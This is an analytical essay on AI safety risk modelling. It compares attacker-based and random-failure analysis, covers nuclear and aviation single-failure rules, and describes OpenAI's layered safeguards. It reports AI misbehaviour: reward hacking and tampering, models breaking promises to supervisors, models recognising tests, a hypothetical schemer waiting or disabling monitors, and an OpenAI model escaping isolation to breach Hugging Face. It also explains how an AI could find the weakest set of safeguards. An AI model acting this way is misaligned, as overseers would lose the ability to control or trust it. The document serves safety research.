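Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, which they interpret as showing that experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. A US military system for predicting crises aimed for 80% accuracy, but an evaluation found that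 a naive model could come close by relying largely on whether a conflict was already under way. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict.

This evidence is a problem for both sides, because even a defender–attacker model, which doesn't need a probability for each attack, depends on somebody's judgment of what the attackers want, what resources they have and which attacks are open to them. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. The Council recommended modelling terrorists' decisions in addition to using event trees, and Ezell and colleagues are willing to use several methods and to revise the probabilities after each change in the defences. The practical difference is that a defender–attacker model recalculates the attacker's choice whenever the defences change, while an expert's estimate stays the same until somebody asks for a new one.

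## Whether a misaligned AI would search for the smallest cut set

An AI developer doesn't know whether its system would ever act as an attacker, whereas a government planning against terrorists knows that some people want to attack it. Estimates based on random failure could be far too low if the AI system would attack, but may be good enough otherwise.

An attacker wants the cut set that is easiest to bring about undetected, which is not always the smallest. But small sets are often easier, because each extra event usually takes more effort and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

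### The argument in steps

The case for treating a misaligned AI as an attacker runs as follows:

1. A capable system pursues a goal.
2. Safeguards stand in its way.
3. The system searches for a way past them.
4. The search finds the weakest combination of safeguards, which therefore fails far more often than chance predicts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) explains the reasoning behind the last two steps through an imaginary conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. The expert describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad, and even trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. But somebody who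 understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

Any fault tree software would discard an event with a probability of 10⁻²³⁰⁰. Yudkowsky's expert adds that hostility matters less here than optimisation. Any process that consistently selects for a particular outcome can push a program into states its designers never imagined. However, no search can find a bad input if the program has none.

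The same conversation explains why a search tends to find shared causes. The philanthropist suggests encrypting a password file and hiding the key somewhere else on the computer. The expert asks why she wouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. If each key had an independent 10% chance of being found, the chance of losing all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But an intruder who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and so has the other five. The flaw that exposes the disk is a single point of failure, and it attracts an intruder because it defeats every hiding place at once.

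Security engineers have long thought this way. *Paranoia is a Virtue*, from a guide to secure programming, points out that ordinary users who run into a rare error try to avoid it afterwards, while attackers look for rare errors and cause them. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier on Security, 2008) gives an everyday example. Bruce Schneier and a friend opened a toy ant farm that came with a mail-in card for ordering the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card.

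### Optimisation without hostility

A search can find a gap in the safeguards even if nothing involved wants to do harm. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. The invented examples in this table concern a developer who wants a safe system and tries to get one by reducing the number of alarms from a monitor.

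| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are only partly correlated | The version with the fewest alarms was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down at extreme values | A version with no alarms at all behaves unlike any that the developer used to test the monitor |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | The developer makes the monitor less sensitive, and the alarms fall but the danger doesn't |
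| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | The system works out what triggers an alarm and does harm in other ways |

Only the adversarial type requires an agent with aims of its own. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal type as especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply, often with little warning.

Suppose that one strategy in 100,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a bug in the scoring program, and that no honest strategy scores above 90%. A strategy chosen at random has a 0.001% chance of exploiting the bug, but if a training process tries a million random strategies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that this one exploits the bug is over 99.99%.

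Optimising a measure does not always go this badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that huge gaps are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The scoring bug is a gap of this kind. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

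It is unknown how far the strong form extends. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalised the idea that a system that uses resources as well as possible can cause a catastrophe if its goal omits some of what people care about. But it notes that none of the studies it reviews addresses what kind of model could show whether Goodhart's law holds on the scale of human extinction.

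The effect is easy to produce on a small scale. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained on four games with built-in loopholes, using reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one game the models could tamper with the reward, and in another they assessed their own work. They often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Penalties are only a partial remedy. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that punishing only the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

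### What a search needs

A system can search for a cut set only if it has a goal that conflicts with the safeguards, knows about them, can act, and can make attempts without revealing itself.

If an AI has no conflicting goal, the safeguards have to handle only accidents and people who misuse the system. A mild conflict may lead to only a narrow search. For example, a coding agent set on passing its tests has a reason to look for ways around a rule against editing the tests, but not for ways to disable a power grid.

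A misaligned AI could use only the cut sets it is able to cause. In the earlier example, causing {A} required 10 units from an attacker and causing {B, C} required 100. A system with 50 units could cause only {A}, and one with 5 could cause neither. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

Quiet attempts can partly replace knowledge of the safeguards, and vice versa. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible plans would defeat the safeguards. A system that knows something about them can rule out some of the 999 plans that would fail in advance, but it can test the remaining plans only by carrying them out.

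| Plans the system can't rule out | Chance of success with one attempt | Chance of success with 100 unnoticed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A system that knows little about the safeguards, and that its developers will catch if it fails, gets one attempt. It resembles a random failure more than an attacker, so multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities gives a reasonable estimate of the danger. A system that knows the safeguards well needs only one attempt. A developer who relies on catching the first failure therefore also has to limit what the system can learn about the safeguards, including what it can learn by practising on a copy of them.

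A misaligned AI, unlike a random failure, can decide not to try. If failure means being shut down, a 0.1% chance of success is a bad bet for a system that cares about the future, and it would do better to behave well and wait. Years without an attempt would then be weak evidence that the system has no conflicting goal. The risk of shutdown deters the system only if developers respond effectively when they catch it. If they mistake the failed attempt for a bug, or stop only the copy that made it, another copy can try the next plan.

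Training works much like a search. It involves an enormous number of attempts, each one adjusts the model, and a failed attempt does no harm, so training can find loopholes even if the model never plans to. These loopholes are in the training tasks, not in the safeguards around a working system. It matters a great deal whether the model learns only the particular loopholes or a general habit of pursuing reward.

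### What models learn to pursue

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the developers behaves just like one that tries to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two models apart, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader can be a test, the program that scores answers in training, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

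Researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and the task required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

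Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The table gives the share of roughly 300 test runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

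The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided increasingly with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

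Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and some models recognised similar set-ups as tests and answered accordingly. The effect may also depend on how a developer trains its models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a course project on one model, so it shows only that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

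A reward-seeker won't necessarily look for a way past its safeguards, because it has a reason to behave if it believes a monitor is grading it. The danger comes when it believes that nobody is checking or that the check has no consequences. That belief could be a shared cause of failure for every layer that relies on the model's good behaviour, even if the model never searches for a cut set.

### How unrewarded traits spread

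Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

change in trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose half of a model's attempts involve working around an obstacle without asking permission. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. Each success earns a reward of 1, and failures earn nothing. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the trait's share rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. A second round raises it to 69%. This assumes that each new version of the model copies attempts in proportion to their reward, which real training does only roughly. In the study's simulation,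 traits correlated with rewarded behaviour became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, although the reward did not depend on them.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressures produce misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause.

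Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the more diverse the training tasks, the more likely reward-seeking is to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, while a trick that suits one task is useless in most others. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still take over if the tasks are varied enough.

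### Less than a worst-case attacker

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares reward-seekers and similar systems with "classic schemers", AIs that share one long-term goal and need control of the world to achieve it. It argues that reward-seekers are safer for three reasons. People can often give them what they want without giving up much. Each copy cares only about its own reward, so it would readily report another copy. They also have to act before the current task ends, so their misbehaviour is usually visible, at least at first.

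Because of these differences, a reward-seeking AI largely cannot complete cut sets that require one copy to take a risk so that another can succeed later. A schemer could have one copy disable a monitor in March so that another could steal a file in June. A reward-seeking copy has no reason to take that risk for a reward that another copy will receive.

Redwood Research still expects reward-seekers to be dangerous, although it calls its analysis speculative. One copy might acquire an ambitious goal and pass it on to others through shared memory, so the goal would have to arise only once. Other AIs or people could bribe reward-seekers with small rewards. A sufficiently capable reward-seeker might also decide that seizing control was the surest way to get its reward. More immediately, reward-seekers may do safety research that looks good but isn't, because they try to do well only where somebody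 might check. A safeguard built on such research could have a latent failure from the day it was installed.

### Accidents, weak systems and unknown intentions

One reply to the argument is that many AI failures are accidents. An agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction was not searching for anything. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers also arose without an attacker. Jackson and colleagues note that Wisakanto's method includes separate searches for hazards that arise from an AI system's competence and from its incompetence. A model that includes only clever attackers would miss the second kind, for which failure rates are the right tool if the data are available.

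Another reply is that today's systems are not capable enough to find and complete a catastrophic cut set. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky objects to relying on this, arguing that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however confident they are that it will fail. For example, he suggests that a self-improving system should suspend itself and wait for a programmer's approval once its progress passes a set limit. If the mechanism worked, the system would be safe whether it improved slowly or in a millisecond.

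This is a sound design principle, but limited capability is still a protection while it lasts. The principle is also hard to follow with a trained model, because developers can't read off what the model is searching for. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joseph Carlsmith, contrasts a schemer with a "training saint", which has the goal that training was meant to give it. Both would get high rewards in training, so developers can't tell from the rewards alone which one they have built.

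Probability still has a place in the analysis because it is uncertain whether a system is a schemer. A developer can assign a probability to that and revise it as evidence comes in. A schemer's choice of cut set, however, is not random, and the safeguards' failure rates are little help in predicting it.

### A model with both parts

An analyst can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by calculating

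P(catastrophe) ≈ m × w + r.

Here m is the probability that the system is both misaligned and capable of searching for a cut set. The worst-case part, w, is the probability that such a system would succeed. If the analyst knows what resources each cut set requires and what resources the system has, w is 1 when the system has enough for at least one set and 0 when it doesn't. Otherwise w is between 0 and 1. The last term, r, is the risk from random failures, taken from the usual fault tree calculation with shared causes included. Simple addition is accurate enough when both parts are small.

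Suppose m is 0.01, w is 0.3 and r is 0.0001 over the period of interest. These numbers and the changes in the table are invented.

| Case | m | w | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| Add a layer that stops 90% of random failures but that the system can easily bypass | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.0030 |
| Close the cheapest cut set | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
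| Find strong evidence that the system is aligned or too weak | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00013 |

At the starting point, 97% of the risk comes from the search, so the extra layer hardly reduces the total, even though it removes nine-tenths of the random risk. In the last row, three-quarters of the risk is random, and the same layer would be well worth having. The random risk and the risk from the search are equal when m is r ÷ w, or about 1 in 3,000. To decide where to spend money, the developer only needs to judge whether m is well above or well below that figure.

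The two parts also add up differently over time. If r is the risk for one year, the random part grows to about 0.001 over ten years. Unless further training or use changes the system's goals, the search part can never exceed m, because a system that is not misaligned in the first year will not become an attacker just because the years pass. Similarly, the risks to a thousand customers using one model are not independent, since a model that is misaligned for one of them is probably misaligned for all.

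A fuller version would include several kinds of misaligned system, each with its own probability and worst case. A 1% chance of a schemer that would succeed 30% of the time contributes 0.003. A 20% chance of a reward-seeker that would succeed 1% of the time contributes 0.002, two-thirds as much. Redwood Research makes a similar case for working on reward-seekers, which it considers more likely than schemers and easier to defend against.

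The two parts are not completely separate. A patient system can wait until a layer is out of action, so the analyst should calculate w with the safeguards at their weakest. The calculation also goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models describe a single moment with a fixed attack and a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting. A new model with better knowledge of its safeguards could raise both m and w, even if every failure rate in r stayed the same.

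Jackson and colleagues report a similar proposal by Touzet and others, who want deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else. The formula is less demanding because a small m can offset a large w. A guarantee would require w to be zero regardless of m, meaning that no cut set is within the system's reach even if it is misaligned. This avoids estimating the system's intentions, but it still depends on a complete list of cut sets and a correct estimate of what the system can do.

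## Rules against single failures in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Guaranteeing that no attacker can complete a cut set requires a full list of cut sets. Nuclear and aviation regulators have a more modest rule that no single failure may cause a disaster, which forbids minimal cut sets of order one. A designer can check a design against this rule by assuming one failure at a time, without knowing how likely each failure is.

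### The nuclear single-failure criterion

The US version dates from 1971 and is in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. It requires important safety systems, such as emergency core cooling, to work even if any one component fails. If a single occurrence disables several components, Appendix A counts all the losses as one failure. For example, a burst pipe that soaks and disables two electrical cabinets is a single failure.

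To apply the criterion, designers assume that an initiating event, such as a leak, has already happened, and then add a failure in the systems that are supposed to deal with it. If we count the leak as an event too, the criterion forbids cut sets of order two that consist of the leak and one such failure.

Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a review for Canada's nuclear regulator, list what else the system usually has to withstand:

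- every further failure that the single failure causes
- every failure that the designer can identify but that tests would not detect
- every failure or unwanted action that causes the initiating event or results from it

If nobody can test a part, the designer has to assume that it is already broken and then add the single failure.

To show compliance, the designer assumes that each component in turn fails in the most harmful way, and checks that the system still does its job. The plant with two pumps does not meet the criterion, because its shared control signal is a single point of failure. Giving each pump its own signal would solve the problem.

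Pumps and valves are active components, which have to move to do their job, while pipes and tanks are passive. Appendix A requires designers to assume that passive parts of electrical systems can fail. The conditions for assuming this in fluid systems have been listed in a footnote as "under development" for more than fifty years. US designers have generally assumed that a seal may leak during the long cooling period after an accident, but not that a second pipe will burst. Under a more definite rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Basic and Vrbanic quote, designers must allow for the failure of a passive part unless they can show with high confidence that it is very unlikely to fail and that the initiating event would not affect it.

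Basic and Vrbanic compared Canada's requirements with those of the IAEA, two European bodies and seven other countries. One important difference is how countries treat equipment that is out of service. If one of a plant's two cooling pumps is being repaired, the failure of the other stops the cooling. US plants may run this way for a limited time specified in their licences. Canada requires safety systems to meet the single-failure criterion in the worst configuration the operator is allowed to use, including during maintenance. Finland requires the most important safety functions to survive one failure while another component is out of service, so a plant that needs one pump must have three.

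### What the nuclear criterion misses

A design can meet the criterion and still be dangerous. Basic and Vrbanic note that a common cause such as a fire, a flood or human intervention could defeat a system that is supposed to tolerate single failures. Appendix A counts all the failures that result from one occurrence as one failure, but designers can't include a shared cause they haven't noticed, such as the cable routes at Browns Ferry.

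Operator errors are another gap in the criterion, because designers mostly apply it to equipment. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned off working pumps. The criterion also covers only the initiating events that designers planned for, and only one independent failure after each.

The criterion ignores probability, so it can favour the riskier of two designs. In the plant with two pumps, the signal fails with probability 0.0001 and each pump fails with probability 0.02. These failures are independent. The table compares two ways to improve the plant.

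| Design | Meets the criterion? | Probability of losing cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original plant | No | 0.0005 |
| A separate control signal for each pump | Yes | 0.0004 |
| One shared signal, but pumps that fail half as often | No | 0.0002 |

Better pumps would reduce the risk by 60% and a second signal by only about 20%, but only the second signal would satisfy the criterion. A rule based on risk could accept the better pumps instead. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied such rules in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), but the criterion is still in Appendix A.

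A good argument for keeping the criterion is that the probabilities may be wrong, and the criterion makes the plant's safety less dependent on any single estimate. Suppose the control signal fails with probability 0.01, a hundred times the analyst's estimate. The design with better pumps and one signal would then lose cooling with probability 0.01, while the design with two signals would lose it with probability 0.0009.

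### The aviation rule

Aviation regulators combine a ban on single failures with a limit on probability. Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aircraft sorts failure conditions by severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives approximate probabilities for each class in its guidance.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
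| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | Remote: about 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Hazardous | Too much work for the crew to cope with reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: about 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: about 10⁻⁹ | No |

The ban on single failures and the limit on the probability of catastrophe rule out different designs. If a manufacturer calculates that a part will fail once in 10 billion hours and destroy the aircraft, the design meets the limit but violates the ban. A design that is lost only when two independent parts both fail satisfies the ban, but if each part fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

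The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended the rule, counts any set of failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent. The aircraft maker Bombardier wanted a definition based on one occurrence that affects one part. Under the FAA's definition, a manufacturer that wants credit for two separate components has to prove that they fail independently.

The ban in Section 25.1309 has exceptions. Other rules cover an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing, for example, because no designer can give an engine a spare rotor. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider, so compliance is not evidence that an aircraft could withstand an attacker.

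### A rule about pairs

The 2024 amendment deals mainly with latent failures. For example, if a backup valve has stuck and nobody knows, the aircraft has only one layer of protection where it seems to have two, and the next failure could destroy it. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with this weakness.

Manufacturers now have to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or else keep the time they can go unnoticed to a minimum. They are exempt if the system would meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions even with the latent failure already present. A stricter test applies to any pair of failures that would cause a catastrophe, if either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show all of the following:

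1. Adding more fault tolerance is impractical.
2. If either latent failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The general limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour still applies. In these invented examples, a latent failure and an active failure together destroy the aircraft, and adding more fault tolerance is impractical.

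| Probability that the latent failure is present | Active failures per flight hour | Average probability of catastrophe per flight hour | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No, the latent failure is too likely |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | No, an aircraft with the latent failure is in too much danger |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | No, the average is too high |

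The second and third designs would have met the limit on average risk, but each has a problem that the average does not show. In the second, one aircraft in a hundred is a single failure away from disaster. In the third, very few aircraft have the latent failure, but each one that does has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster every hour.

The FAA first proposed limiting the probability of almost every significant latent failure to 1 in 1,000. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures a catastrophe required, even in cut sets of order five. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept a binding limit only for pairs of failures that could together cause a catastrophe. European regulators had already introduced very similar requirements in 2020.

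### How the 737 MAX got through

A ban on single catastrophic failures works only if manufacturers correctly identify which failures are catastrophic. MCAS, a flight control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. The ban on single failures therefore did not apply, and the activation only had to be remote, which means a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, that limit allows 12 such events a year. The catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ would allow about one in 830 years.

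False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The cut set was therefore {false reading, crew does not recover}, which has order two. Boeing had treated a crew's failure to recover as very unlikely, but it happened on two of these three flights.

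If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have broken the rule. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors. The 2024 amendment would not have prevented the original mistake, because the problem was the classification, not an undetected failure. US accident investigators had made a more relevant recommendation in 2014, that the FAA train its engineers to check that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology.

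In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. As with MCAS, underestimating the danger led to weaker protection. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models above a set level of capability, which requires about 20% more computing.

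### What AI laws and policies require

AI laws mostly require developers to have a safety process but let them choose the safeguards. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a risk policy. They can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter decide what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The Code also provides for independent outside evaluators, but it does not ban single points of failure. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU and California obligations, including some risks from models that OpenAI uses only internally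 and that might evade oversight.

The AI Act does have a two-person rule, but for a much narrower danger. Nobody may act on a match from a high-risk system for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

AI companies' safety policies usually divide responsibility without giving each person a veto. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If the leadership rejects a necessary safeguard, only the committee is left to stop the mistake. OpenAI began rewriting the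 framework in August 2026.

Other proposals call for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage developers to write them and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

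A safety case doesn't have to include a test for single failures. A developer could argue that one very good safeguard was enough, which the aviation rule would not accept for a catastrophic failure.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before leaving the company, has called for an approach closer to aviation's. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he argues that laboratories need redundant safeguards so that an inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster". The article also reports that after a White House meeting, AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules.

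### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that if one layer fails, the others are meant to prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

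This design aim does not ban single failures, because an alarm that comes too late to prevent a catastrophe could still satisfy it. OpenAI does apply something close to a no-single-failure rule to part of its network. SecurityWeek reports that the company has redrawn its network boundaries so that an intrusion into one computing job can't by itself open a route to the internet or to internal networks.

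The July escape shows why OpenAI needed this. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model used an internal service for software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate left files there as messages to each other, and the service also gave them a route to the internet. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet both depended on this service, so they would have counted as one under the FAA's definition.

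OpenAI now surrounds its research models with three barriers: a sandbox that limits what each model can do, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It has teams of its own strongest models try to break through them. A central system, the Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops, so that they don't keep running without a way to stop them.

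A monitor protects people only if somebody acts on its warning in time. On 20 September, a research agent found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A 35-second switch shortens only the delay after someone decides to use it. OpenAI has also set jobs to stop automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

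### What would count as one component

A single-failure rule for AI could copy the nuclear one and assume that an initiating event, such as a model trying to escape, has occurred. The developer would have to show that people would remain safe if any one safeguard also failed.

Deciding what counts as one safeguard would be harder. A pump is a distinct physical part, but one AI model may write code, review code and monitor other models. Under the FAA's definition, safeguards count as one unless the developer can show that they are independent. Yang's two AI judges would fail such a test because they often missed the same dangerous actions. A fixed rule and an AI judge would be more likely to pass.

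Support systems would also have to count as components, including the service that distributes software, the accounts that can change permissions, and the staff who can override an alarm. If one employee can switch off both the monitor and the isolation, that employee's account is a single point of failure, however different the two safeguards are.

Someone must also judge whether the evidence of independence is good enough. In aviation and nuclear power, a government regulator makes the final decision, though the FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own staff. At OpenAI, the internal advisory group can check decisions about safeguards, and a board committee supervises. Outside reviewers such as METR may see private information, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help create an independent AI auditing profession.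 One covers the infrastructure for safety assessments, and the other covers standards for auditors. An auditor would need to see designs, access rights and records of past failures, as well as each safeguard's test results.

The developer should not be able to avoid the rule by assuming that its model is weak. Boeing's classification allowed a design that relied on a single sensor, and OpenAI's estimate led to a model going unmonitored. One solution would be to treat every new frontier model as capable of catastrophe until tests show otherwise. This would be expensive and would sometimes delay harmless models. It would also depend on the tests, and Robinson warns that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

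### Misalignment as a latent failure

Undetected misalignment resembles a latent failure because it may be present from the day a developer deploys a model, may cause no visible trouble, and removes a layer of protection that everybody believes is working. This resemblance is a reason to base AI rules on the 2024 aviation amendment's conditions for pairs of failures, but two of those conditions would be hard to apply.

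Take the limit of 1 in 1,000 on latent failures. Aircraft engineers can usually meet it by inspecting the part more often, because an inspection finds the fault and resets the clock. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and has a test that catches 80% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

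(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01,

which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the test would have to catch about 98% of misaligned models. Repeating the same test won't help if the model passes by recognising it, since it will probably recognise it again.

The condition on the remaining risk is even harder to apply to AI, because it assumes that the next failure happens at random, and a misaligned AI might search for one. A latent failure also usually affects only some aircraft in a fleet, whereas every copy of a misaligned model has the same flaw.

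The exemption in the amendment avoids both problems. It lets a manufacturer set the probability of the latent failure to 1, by assuming it has already occurred, and then show that the rest of the system is still safe enough. An AI developer could likewise assume that its model is misaligned and give alignment training no credit. OpenAI comes close to this during research, when it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. This table, based on 日本時事新聞's account, shows that it relies more on alignment at later stages.

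| Stage | Main layers | What is left if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Some are meant to stop people from misusing a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and may do little against a model that causes harm on its own initiative. When staff use a model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so if monitoring also failed, there could be very little left to stop the model from causing harm. After public release, OpenAI still has access controls and can ban users. But if the model is misaligned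 and the classifiers miss a dangerous action, the main safeguard left is an investigation, which begins after the action has happened.
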